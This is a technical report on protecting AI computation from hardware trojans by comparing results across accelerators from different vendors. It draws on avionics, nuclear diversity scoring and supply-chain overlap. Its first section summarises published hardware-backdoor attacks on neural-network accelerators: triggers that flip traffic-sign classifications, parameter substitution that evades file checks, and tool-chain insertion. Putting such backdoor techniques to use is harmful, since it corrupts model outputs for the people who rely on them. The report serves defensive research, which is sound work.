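# Using accelerators from different vendors to defend AI computation against hardware trojans

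## Hardware trojans and why identical chips fail together

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design, fabrication or packaging. AI accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A trojan in an accelerator can make a model give wrong answers even when the model, its software and its input are intact, so checking those parts won't reveal it. One defence is to repeat the computation on a chip from another vendor and compare the results. Aircraft and reactor engineers already use this principle to guard against accidental flaws, but for AI computation it is still mostly a proposal.

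### How a trojan enters a chip and what it does there

Few companies make a chip alone. A design team typically combines its own work with ready-made blocks licensed from other firms (IP cores). Commercial software turns the written description of the circuit into a network of logic gates, and the files go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The chips are then packaged and shipped. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) lists four parties who could plant a trojan, often without help from the others: the designer, the supplier of a licensed block, an outsider who intercepts the design files in transit, and the foundry. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, adds untrusted design tools. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby,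 2012), a paper from Australia's defence research organisation, treats every stage of development, manufacturing and distribution as an opportunity to insert a trojan.

A trojan usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. According to Hamlet and colleagues, a trigger may be a particular combination or sequence of signals, or a timer that expires after the chip has run for a set period; some trojans have no trigger and are always on. A payload may falsify a result by inverting a signal, or it may leak data. The change to the chip can be very small. Some trojans add no circuitry and only alter the shapes of wires or the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves.

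Buyers cannot rule out a trojan by inspection. Modern circuits are too complex for anyone to prove them clean or test every state. Laboratories can compare a suspect chip with a clean reference, but Warnecke and colleagues point out that no clean reference exists if the designer or the supplier of a circuit block inserted the trojan. An analyst could image the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit, but would then have to recognise malicious logic in an unfamiliar design and repeat the work for the next chip.

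### Trojans in neural network accelerators

Warnecke and colleagues built a working hardware trojan. An accelerator's maker does not know which models customers will run on it, so the researchers designed the trojan to be manufactured empty and loaded once the chip is in use. The attacker obtains a copy of the model and searches for the smallest set of parameter changes that makes it misread inputs carrying a chosen pattern but handle ordinary inputs as before. The attacker then loads those few values into the trojan. Whenever the accelerator fetches the model's parameters from memory, the trojan replaces the targeted ones with the attacker's values. The model file outside the chip never changes, so it still passes a cryptographic check.

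The team put this trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA (a chip whose circuit the owner configures after manufacture), to attack a model that recognises traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters, or 0.069% of the total. It enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. When a pattern covering 6.25% of the image appeared on a stop sign, the model classified the sign as "right of way" in 78.15% of cases. On ordinary images, accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model after quantization (the routine rounding of parameters to small integers), so an owner who tested only accuracy on such images would not detect the trojan.

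The attacker needs influence over the chip's manufacture and later access to both the model and the device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this within reach of states and large corporations. They also expect the attack to work on fixed-function chips such as Google's TPU, whose architecture is similar, though they did not build the attack on such a chip.

Later work reduced the hardware an attack needs. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the model so that at most three neurons give unusually high values when the trigger pattern is present. One small circuit monitors a few bits of those values, and a second pushes the output towards the attacker's class. The simplest version misclassified every triggered image while adding as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power. Help Net Security's account of the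 work, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, reports a larger increase in power use on one of three chip designs, about 1% for the simple circuit and a few percent for the more elaborate one. Without the malicious chip, the same altered model sent fewer than 1% of triggered images to the wrong class. Comparing outputs could therefore expose the attack, because a clean chip and a trojaned chip running identical files would disagree on triggered images.

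The newest demonstration, *FINN-Tro* (2026), attacks the tool chain. FINN is software that generates an accelerator circuit from a trained model, and the attack inserts the trojan while FINN writes the circuit description. Nothing in the design flow detected the trojan, and on a real board it reduced the model's accuracy as intended while speed stayed close to normal. Counters trigger it, so it needs no special input.

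None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU or a language model, and Amgain and colleagues explicitly exclude GPUs. Swarup Bhunia, one of the HAMLOCK team, told Help Net Security that he expects the triggering method to generalise to language models on FPGAs and custom chips, and that work on this is under way.

It is less clear whether anyone has planted such a trojan outside a laboratory. *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, an article about a 2017 paper on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, reports no known case of malicious circuitry being found in a military or commercial chip. It attributes the known incidents to firmware, and most of them to honest mistakes such as leaving a test interface enabled. Amgain and colleagues, by contrast, cite documented backdoors in the silicon of military-grade FPGAs, but concede that nobody has observed widespread incidents in deep learning accelerators.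 The case for a defence therefore rests far more on laboratory demonstrations and the difficulty of detection than on recorded attacks.

### Redundancy, and how it fails

Redundancy means running the same computation several times so that a failure in one run does not go unnoticed. Each run is a copy, and the component that compares their results is the comparator. If two copies differ, the comparator can detect that at least one is wrong but cannot identify which. With three copies, it can override a single wrong result by taking the majority. Engineers call these arrangements dual and triple modular redundancy, and *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* describes both as ways to reach the highest integrity level in safety-critical systems. Tesla's driving computer, an example with two copies, has two AI chips and acts on their consensus,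 according to CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*.

The third copy need not run all the time. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (Hasan, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that runs two versions of a program and compares their results. If the results differ, it runs a third version and takes the majority result.

Majority voting works very well against random faults. Suppose each of three chips gives a wrong result with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least two chips fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. The true risk is even lower, because two faulty chips would also have to produce the same wrong answer to win the vote.

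This calculation holds only if the chips fail independently. Suppose three accelerators of the same model all contain the trojan from the traffic-sign experiment, loaded with the same values, and each processes the same image of a stop sign with the attacker's pattern on it. They swap the same parameters and perform the same integer arithmetic, so all three output "right of way" and the comparator accepts the result. The trojan doesn't succeed on every image, but this doesn't help, because when it fails on one chip it fails on the other two as well. The chance of a wrong result is therefore the chance that the trigger appears, which the attacker controls, rather than three in a million.

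| Chips, all shown a stop sign with the trigger pattern | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no trojan, random fault in A | wrong | stop | stop | stop |
| Same model, same trojan in all | right of way | right of way | right of way | right of way |
| Three vendors, trojan in A only | right of way | stop | stop | stop |
| Three vendors, one attacker in A and B | right of way | right of way | stop | right of way |

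Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several redundant copies fail together. Nuclear texts call it a common-cause failure. Hamlet and colleagues point out that a trojan in a design file, like an unintentional design error, is present in every chip made from that file, and that the effect on the system is the same whether the cause was malice or accident.

Identical chips can still expose a trojan in at least two cases, though an operator cannot rely on either. If the attacker has armed only one chip, the comparator will detect the difference. With a counter-based trigger like those in *FINN-Tro*, copies that start together and process the same work will reach the trigger count together, but if someone restarts one of them in the meantime, it may reach the count at a different time.

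### Chips from separate supply chains

The remedy is design diversity, called dissimilarity in aviation texts, which means building the redundant copies from different designs so that they do not share a flaw. Beaumont and colleagues observe that physically identical processors would be "identically vulnerable". They say that independent companies should write the circuit descriptions with different design tools, and that independent foundries should make the chips with different manufacturing processes and different libraries of basic circuit elements. An attacker would then need large-scale collusion to get the same trojan, or cooperating trojans, into all the variants. Bentham's Gaze likewise calls for chips from disjoint supply chains.

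The evidence that using processors from different sources works as intended is weaker than the argument for it. The SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical processor cores on a single FPGA. Its designers maintain that their analysis of the architecture is still valid, which is fair for the voting mechanism. But the experiment could not test the assumption the defense depends on, that processors from different sources share no trojans.

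There are other ways to get diversity, and some cost less. Hamlet and colleagues generate variants of a circuit automatically. One of their methods uses machine learning to find suspicious parts of a circuit and then alters them, which eliminated or disrupted the trojans in more than 80% of their benchmark cases. Only someone with the design files can do this. Hasan and colleagues keep the chip and vary the program, hoping that a rare sequence of instructions that triggers the trojan in one version will not occur in another. Their method has low coverage of simple triggers and may miss a trojan in the processor's cache memory. It is also weak here if the trigger is in the data, because every version of the program must process the same image. A buyer of finished accelerators can see neither the design files nor the inside of the chip, so a second vendor is the most direct way to get a different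 circuit.

Design diversity protects the correctness of results, but not the secrecy of data. A trojan can leak model weights or user data through a radio signal or variations in power draw while the chip still returns correct answers, and each additional vendor's chip that handles the data is another place it could leak from. To limit such leaks, the system built by Beaumont and colleagues also moves a program from one group of processors to another as it runs, so that each handles only fragments. In a test with an encryption algorithm, no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key material at once. Comparing results can also create a narrow channel for leaks. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a malicious device can deliberately return a wrong answer, and the resulting rejection conveys one bit to anyone watching.

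### Use in practice

A limited search found no AI developer, government or standard that in 2025 or 2026 used or recommended accelerators from different vendors to protect against trojans. The search may have missed examples because it did not cover publications by the US standards institute NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the AI laboratories themselves. One likely reason for the lack of examples is the overhead and complexity of using different designs. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, NVIDIA researchers studying random faults in self-driving cars judged design diversity hard to use there for these reasons and looked for an alternative with less overhead.

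The closest current proposals come from research on how rival states, which have an unusually strong reason to distrust each other's chips, could verify an agreement about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared data centre for rerunning AI workloads and finds it unclear how the parties could become confident that none of the many suppliers, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses whether two or more independently designed, untrusted systems could check each other if no single device can win everyone's trust. It does not settle the question, and it discusses the idea for network equipment rather than accelerators.

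A 2026 working paper by Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises researchers to give up, for now, on processors that two rival nations could both trust. Instead, each side would rerun a sample of the AI workloads on hardware that it trusts, and the system would release a finding only if the two sides' results agreed. For the simpler devices that record network traffic, he suggests using several units from different supply chains that check one another. The proposal relies on design diversity, as does the scheme of Beaumont and colleagues, but in their scheme the owner trusts none of the processors and relies on the differences between them, whereas each of Cankaya's parties starts with hardware it already trusts. The paper is a draft that invites correction, and nobody has yet built the system it describes.

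## How aircraft and reactor engineers decide how different two computers must be

Engineers in other fields already run different types of computer side by side. The Airbus A320, certified in early 1988, carries flight computers from two suppliers with two types of microprocessor, and the Boeing 777 uses three types. The US nuclear regulator sponsored a method for scoring how different two systems are. An AI operator can reuse much of this work, but the engineers were guarding against honest mistakes, and some of their judgements change when the fault is deliberate.

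### The Airbus A320

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers convert the pilot's movements of the controls into electrical commands for the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The A320 has five of these computers and can fly safely with only one working. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain that the five are not all alike because a common-mode failure could disable the whole electrical flight control system. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers around Motorola's 68010 microprocessor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers around Intel's 80186. The two groups also used different circuit architectures and functional specifications.

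Each computer has two physically separate channels, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. The control channel commands the control surfaces while the monitor channel checks it. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next one in order of priority takes over. The five computers are of two types, and the two channels in each run different software, so the aircraft carries four software packages instead of one. The different software in each channel reduces the risk that one error drives a control surface to the wrong position, while the second type of computer makes it less likely that one error shuts down all five.

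Briere and colleagues describe how engineers varied the coding on the A340, though they name no programming languages or compilers for the earlier A320. On the A340, a software tool generates part of the code for the primary computers, using one translator for the control channel and another for the monitor channel, while programmers write the code for the secondary computers by hand. They also stress that dissimilarity is an extra precaution and that they did not put less effort into software quality because of it.

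Each type of A320 computer uses one type of microprocessor, so a trojan in the 68010 would probably be present on both sides of the comparison inside an elevator and aileron computer. The two channels run different software, which might prevent them from triggering the trojan together. But if the trigger were in flight data that both channels receive, both could produce the same wrong command, and the computer would not disconnect. The computers with the Intel processor take over from a failed computer but do not routinely check its answers. An AI operator who copied this arrangement by keeping a second vendor's chips as spares would get little protection against silently corrupted results, and would instead need to compare results between chips from different vendors.

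### The Boeing 777

The three primary flight computers of the 777 share one design, with the differing hardware inside each computer. According to Flight International, every computer contains three "lanes", each with a different set of microprocessors, its own power supply and its own connection to the aircraft's data network. All the lanes perform identical calculations. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes two rounds of comparison. Within a computer, the lanes compare their outputs, and two lanes that agree mark a deviating third lane as failed. The three computers then compare their commands for each actuator (the device that moves a control surface), and each sends out the middle of the three values. A computer works normally with two lanes and shuts down if it loses another.

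Bartley, a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes "identical", which conflicts with the magazine's account. A third source also describes different processors, so he may have meant that the lanes do the same job. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* describes how the design changed while GEC Avionics was working on it. The first concept had twelve processors of three types, each with its own language: Inmos Transputers programmed in Occam, Motorola 68020s in Ada and Intel 80386s in C. By 1994 the plan was for nine processors, again of three types: the Motorola 68040, Intel 80486 and AMD 29050. All nine would be programmed in Ada, and the designers were still considering using three different compilers.

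All nine processors probably run the same source code, though the evidence for this is informal. In the online discussion *Ada / Boeing 777*, Ken Garlington (1996), who worked for Lockheed, not Boeing, recalled from conference material that all nine ran the same code, which three compilers translated for the three types of processor. Simon Pilgrim, who posted from a BAE Systems address, wrote that the project started with C, Ada and PL/M and then moved to a subset of Ada on three types of processor. His list of original languages differs from the one in Lala and Harper, but the accounts agree that Ada replaced the mixture.

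A trojan in the AMD processor would be present in one lane of each flight computer, or three lanes out of nine. If it corrupted a command, the other two lanes in each computer would outvote it. A bug in the common Ada source would affect all nine lanes alike, so choosing the middle of three values would not correct it. Comparing lanes would also miss a design flaw in the four identical units downstream, which convert the flight computers' commands into analogue signals for the actuators.

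| Fault | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one type of processor | The other type of computer takes over, provided that the two channels disagree | The other two lanes outvote the bad one in every computer |
| Bug in one program | The four software packages limit its spread | Probably affects all nine lanes |
| Compiler error | Unclear | Outvoted, if each type of processor has its own compiler |
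| Error in the specification | Two functional specifications limit its spread | Probably affects all nine lanes |
| Loss of all digital flight computers | Mechanical control of the rudder and horizontal stabiliser | A direct mode through the mainly analogue units, and mechanical control of two spoilers and the stabiliser trim |

For AI computation the 777 is the better model, because every comparison within one of its computers is between different chip designs. The 777 is also unusual. Lala and Harper judged that its design diversity went "well beyond" anything tried before, in practice or in research. The Space Shuttle's backup computer ran independently written software on the same hardware as the four primary computers. The engine controllers that Lala and Harper surveyed used no design diversity, and neither did the planned control computer of the US Navy's Seawolf submarine.

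### Putting a number on diversity

Airbus and Boeing relied on engineering judgement to decide how much difference was enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted a method its reviewers could apply consistently to digital safety systems. In 2010 it published *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote with an NRC colleague. Once a plant's owner has established that a safety system needs diversity, the method helps determine how much it needs.

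The researchers sorted designs into three strategies:

- **Strategy A** combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital electronics.
- **Strategy B** combines distinct approaches within one technology, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and an FPGA.
- **Strategy C** combines different architectures within one approach, such as a Pentium and a PowerPC processor.

The choice of technology is one of seven attributes. The others are the equipment manufacturer, the logic processing equipment (the processors and how they are connected), the function (the physical means of making the reactor safe), the life-cycle (who designed, managed and tested the system), the signal (what the sensors measure) and the logic (the algorithms and software). Each attribute has three or four criteria, ranked from most to least effective. The most effective criterion for equipment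 manufacturer, for example, is different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs, and the least effective is one manufacturer with two versions of the same design.

Appendix A turns this list into a score, using two sets of weights. The first set is based on the rank of each criterion within its attribute, which comes from NRC guidance published in 1994. A criterion of rank *M* among *N* receives the weight (*N* − *M* + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + *N*). Four criteria therefore receive 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and three receive 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167.

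The second set of weights compares the attributes with one another. For each attribute, the researchers counted how often existing diversity strategies had used its criteria and divided by how often they could have. The manufacturer attribute has four criteria, so the fifteen strategies could have used them 60 times. They used them 15 times, which gives a weight of 0.25. To score a design, an engineer adds up the weights of the criteria it meets within each attribute, multiplies each sum by the attribute's weight, adds the seven results and multiplies the total by 100. The engineer then divides by 271, the average score of the existing strategies, to get the normalised score. A normalised score of 1.0 or more counts as sufficient.

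In the appendix's examples, a typical reactor protection system scored 152, or 0.56 after normalisation. A separate backup system proposed for a US reactor, with different technology from a different company, scored 336, or 1.24.

The numbers are less objective than they look. The researchers assumed that popular kinds of diversity are effective, and they set the pass mark at the average of existing practice, so some of the designs used to calculate it must fail. They also left spacecraft and aircraft out when calculating the weights, because limits on size and mass restrict design choices there. The A320 and the 777, the two best-known examples of mixed computers, therefore had no influence on the result.

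### Scoring a GPU and a TPU

The NRC's worksheet can be applied to accelerators, though it wasn't designed for them. For example, a GPU from one company and a TPU from Google might run the same model on the same input, each with its own vendor's compiler and software libraries. Both are digital chips, which rules out Strategy A. A GPU runs many small programs in parallel, whereas a TPU passes numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers. That difference falls between the examples for Strategies B and C, so the calculation below uses Strategy C, the more cautious choice.

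| Attribute (weight) | Credit for the GPU and TPU | Sum of criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (1.000) | Different architectures | 0.167 | 16.7 |
| Equipment manufacturer (0.250) | Different manufacturers, fundamentally different designs | 0.400 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment (0.644) | Different processor architecture, component integration and data flow | 0.700 | 45.1 |
| Function (0.600) | None: both perform the same computation | 0 | 0 |
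| Life-cycle (0.683) | Different companies, designers and testers | 0.700 | 47.8 |
| Signal (0.867) | None: both receive the same input | 0 | 0 |
| Logic (0.733) | Different order of execution and runtime environment | 0.500 | 36.7 |
| **Total** | | | **156** |

Dividing 156 by 271 gives 0.58, far below the threshold and close to the score of the reactor protection system without its backup. Some of the entries are debatable, but the pair stays below the threshold even with more generous scoring. Counting it as Strategy B raises the score to 0.70, and also giving full marks for logic, which would require different algorithms, raises it to 0.83. Two attributes still contribute nothing, because a repeated AI computation has to use the same input and do the same calculation for the results to be comparable, whereas a reactor's backup system can measure a different physical quantity and shut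 the reactor down by a different mechanism.

A low score is therefore no reason to dismiss the pair. A bigger problem is that the weights barely penalise a shared manufacturer. If one company made both chips, with fundamentally different designs and separate management, design and test teams, the manufacturer credit and the top credit under "life-cycle" would each fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Together these changes remove only 9 points and lower the normalised score from 0.58 to 0.54. Such a small drop is reasonable for honest mistakes, since separate teams within one company can make different errors. But if the company itself, or someone with access to all its designs, planted a trojan, the second chip might offer no protection.

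The worksheet also has no line for the foundry, the chip design software or the circuit blocks that two companies may license from the same supplier. A trojan could enter through any of these. An AI operator could still use the seven attributes as a checklist, but would have to add those lines and judge them separately, so that a high score elsewhere could not make up for a shared supplier.

### What the US regulator accepts

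In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), Revision 9 of its guidance to staff who review digital safety systems, the NRC cautions that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that it should not be the sole basis for claiming adequate diversity. The underlying federal regulation is broader and gives no number, requiring designers of reactor protection systems to use techniques such as functional diversity, or diversity in component design, "to the extent practical".

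Reviewers look for what could make redundant parts of a system fail together. The NRC's guidance lists three warning signs: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies between the parts, especially where they share resources. Accelerators from two vendors avoid identical chip designs, but they may still run copies of the same software and depend on the same suppliers.

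The policy has also become more flexible. In 2023 the Commission approved, with edits, a staff proposal to let applicants use risk analysis to show that they have enough protection. The proposal included the option of no diverse automatic backup for a safety function. However, the guidance does not cover malice. It defines common-cause failure as the result of a hidden design defect. If an applicant describes cybersecurity features, reviewers check only that those features do not make the safety system less reliable.

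### Do different designs fail independently?

The majority-voting calculation in the previous section assumed that chips fail independently. Different designs do not guarantee this, and the best evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the results. If versions A and B fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same input is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

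John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from the same specification and in the same programming language. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that only six versions were free of faults. Versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a finding with high statistical confidence. The researchers attributed the coincident failures to the programmers' tendency to make similar mistakes, not to the specification, which had undergone careful independent review.

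Critics objected that professional programmers might have done better than students. Bishop also points out that the interceptor program combines many conditions with OR logic, which returns "true" if at least one condition is true. A wrong value for one condition therefore stays hidden as long as another condition is true. Since all versions receive the same input, their hidden errors tend to affect the output at the same moments. Bishop estimates that this could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more frequent than if the versions failed independently, even if their internal errors were unrelated. The experiment may therefore be close to a worst case.

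Diversity can still help when versions do not fail independently. If three of the 27 versions vote, the chance that most of them are fault-free is only 12.6%. But no single fault appeared in more than four versions, and Bishop calculates that three randomly chosen versions would mask each other's faults in about 94% of cases if different faults did not coincide. Other experiments found uneven gains. In a NASA study with 20 versions, groups of three reduced the failure rate only fourfold on average compared with a single version, although 60% to 80% of the groups masked every failure. In a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the average improvement after the first acceptance test was about thirteenfold.

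Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a theoretical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team is more likely to get the hard ones wrong. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. The probability that one version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so joint failures are more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently.

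A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and on each of the remaining 1%, each version independently has a 10% chance of failing. A single version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The actual joint failure rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher.

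In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined the theory to cover teams that use different methods, where an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance can be zero or negative. If it is negative, versions built with deliberately different methods should in principle fail together less often than independent versions would. In the example, if the 1% of inputs that are hard for one method were easy for the other, the two versions would never fail together.

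Bishop and his colleagues took early versions of programs for reactor protection, switched individual faults on and off, and measured how often pairs of faults caused failures at the same time. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. The most extreme of the less frequent pairs could never cause both programs to fail on the same input, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

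These experiments used programs rather than chips, but they are still relevant because engineers write chip designs in hardware description languages, and the NRC counts logic developed this way as software. Two teams designing accelerators may well make mistakes on the same difficult arithmetic cases.

With trojans, the attacker chooses the hard inputs, which are the ones that carry the trigger. If two unconnected attackers put trojans with separate secret triggers into two vendors' chips, the same input will almost never trigger both, so the covariance is close to zero. A single attacker who can tamper with both chips can give them the same trigger, and differences between the circuits then help only to the extent that they make the second trojan harder to build. How likely one attacker is to be able to tamper with both depends on what the two supply chains share, which the next section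 covers.

### Butler's objection

Some engineers doubt that mixing hardware is worth the trouble. In *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA report, Butler (2008) writes that he knows of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, whereas many have been lost to errors in application software. He credits the lower complexity of hardware and the hardware industry's stricter verification. He argues that adding a second type of processor to guard against such a rare fault can easily mean spending effort on a minor risk.

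Butler also warns that dissimilar hardware can do harm. Every redundant system needs additional logic to compare results, exclude failed parts and hand over control, and a mistake in that logic can bring down the entire system. In flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter, most of the problems came from defects in this logic. Lala and Harper similarly write that in the 1970s it was "all too easy" to build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer. Butler would use dissimilar hardware only where the engineers commit to formal methods, which prove mathematically that the managing logic is correct for all possible inputs.

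The first half of this objection relies on past accident rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of trojans. Years of trouble-free use are good evidence against an accidental design error, because every hour of operation gives the error another chance to appear, but they are much weaker evidence against a trojan that activates only on a secret trigger. The traffic-sign trojan, for example, could have gone unnoticed through years of service with ordinary images. The attacker can also time the failures to do the most damage.

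Few real attacks have been documented, though, and a second vendor's chips cost money whether or not anyone attacks. An operator has to decide whether to buy them based mainly on how much harm a wrong result could do and who would have the access and motive to tamper with the chips. Butler's conclusion probably holds for a system that recommends films, but it is much less convincing for a computation that a hostile state would want to corrupt.

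Butler's warning about the managing logic applies fully to AI, and trojans make it more serious because an attacker who controls the comparator does not need to touch either accelerator. But most AI computations allow more time than flight control does. According to Lala and Harper, an unstable fighter can go out of control if it does not receive correct commands every 40 to 100 milliseconds, so its computers must choose an answer and continue. An operator who checks a batch of model outputs can usually withhold them when two chips disagree and investigate later.

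Bishop calls such an arrangement a fail-safe pair, which is unsafe only if both versions are faulty. If each version has a 90% chance of being free of faults and, pessimistically, all faulty versions share the same fault, the pair is safe in 99% of cases and the vote of three in 97%. Withholding a result also takes less logic than choosing a winner and handing over control, so the formal proof that Butler asks for should be easier. However, a trojan in either chip can block the output by returning a wrong answer.

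## Finding what two vendors' chips share and estimating the protection

NVIDIA and AMD design competing GPUs, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main processors for both, as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators. An operator who repeats a computation on any two of these uses two designs made by one manufacturer, and the chips may also share suppliers of circuit blocks, memory and server parts. Every supplier, tool or component that both chips depend on is a shared layer. A second vendor protects against trojans inserted in the parts of the first vendor's supply chain that the two don't share, but one attacker in a shared layer may be able to compromise both chips.

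### Listing the shared layers

An operator can find the shared layers by writing out the two supply chains side by side:

1. Identify the exact product, because two versions of one chip can have different suppliers.
2. Name the company responsible for each layer of each chip.
3. Ask those companies about their own suppliers, at least one step further back.
4. Mark each layer as different, the same or unknown, and treat an unknown layer as the same until the vendor answers.
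5. For each layer that is the same, judge whether someone there could make both chips return matching wrong answers.

The list of layers starts with the chip's designer and any design-service partner, a company such as Broadcom that turns a customer's plans into a chip that a foundry can make. Next come the licensed circuit blocks, the design software and the foundry. Most large accelerators also have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips next to the processor, and a packaging company joins the stacks to the processor. The server adds its maker, a board controller (a small computer that manages power and updates) and firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs each device. For AI work, the list also includes the network and the host processor that sends data to the accelerator. Compilers and other software can be shared too, but that problem belongs with porting the model.

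The exact product matters because different companies can help design different versions of a chip, as reportedly happened with Google's eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, the Taiwanese company MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for this generation. Citing Counterpoint Research, the Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC* that Google designs the 8t's computing die and MediaTek supplies its input/output die (a die is a single piece of silicon). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited in UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, attributes the 8i to Broadcom. Sources disagree about when MediaTek started. Jacobs's *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips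 toward a billion-dollar bet on AI* reports that it worked on the input/output modules of the previous generation, Ironwood.

An operator who wants to know the source of the memory in an older TPU may be able to find out only from Broadcom. When Broadcom handles a whole TPU, it also buys the memory and adds 15–20% to the price, according to ServerNews. From the TPU 8t onwards, Google buys the memory directly.

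Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020), in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, explain why the questions should cover at least the vendors' direct suppliers. They studied products that combine ready-made dies from several vendors. A die vendor may have licensed blocks from another company and sent the design to an outside foundry, so one dishonest employee at the block supplier or the foundry could put trojans in dies from several vendors. They count a pair of dies as safe only if the two have different block suppliers, different die vendors and different foundries.

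### What the main accelerators have in common

Almost every pair of leading accelerators fails that test because the two chips share a foundry. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that TSMC makes the custom chips of all five of the largest cloud and AI companies, and that Broadcom and Marvell hold about 95% of the market for helping design such chips. Marvell works with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia.

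The table below lists the main layers. Entries marked with an asterisk come from general industry knowledge rather than a 2025 or 2026 report, so a buyer should confirm them first.

| Accelerator | Designer and design partner | Foundry | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA R200 | NVIDIA | TSMC* | HBM4, supplier to confirm | TSMC* |
| AMD MI455X | AMD | TSMC* | HBM4, supplier to confirm | TSMC* |
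| Google TPU 8t | Google, with MediaTek | TSMC | HBM3E, supplier to confirm | TSMC |
| Google TPU 8i | Google, with Broadcom | TSMC | HBM3E, supplier to confirm | TSMC |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell | TSMC | HBM*, supplier to confirm | TSMC* |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei | SMIC* | HBM*, supplier to confirm | To confirm |
| Groq LPU, first generation | Groq* | GlobalFoundries* | On the processor itself, no stacks* | To confirm |

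Suppliers for the remaining layers are harder to identify from public sources and can change from one order to the next, but some overlap is likely. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software for designing advanced chips, so two Western vendors probably share at least one of them. Board controllers also come from a few companies, and one server maker may build machines for several accelerator vendors.

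Most pairs therefore differ in designer but not in foundry:

| Pair | Designer and design partner | Foundry | Other overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t and TPU 8i | Same designer, different partners | Same | Probably most other layers |
| NVIDIA R200 and AMD MI455X | Different | Same | Both use HBM4 |
| NVIDIA R200 and TPU 8i | Different | Same | The network, if the operator rents both from Google |
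| TPU 8i and Trainium | Different | Same | Memory supplier to confirm |
| AMD MI455X and TPU 8tx | Different | Same | An AMD processor controls the TPU system |
| NVIDIA R200 and Huawei Ascend | Different | Different | Design software and memory to confirm |
| NVIDIA R200 and first-generation Groq LPU | Different | Different | Design software and server parts to confirm |

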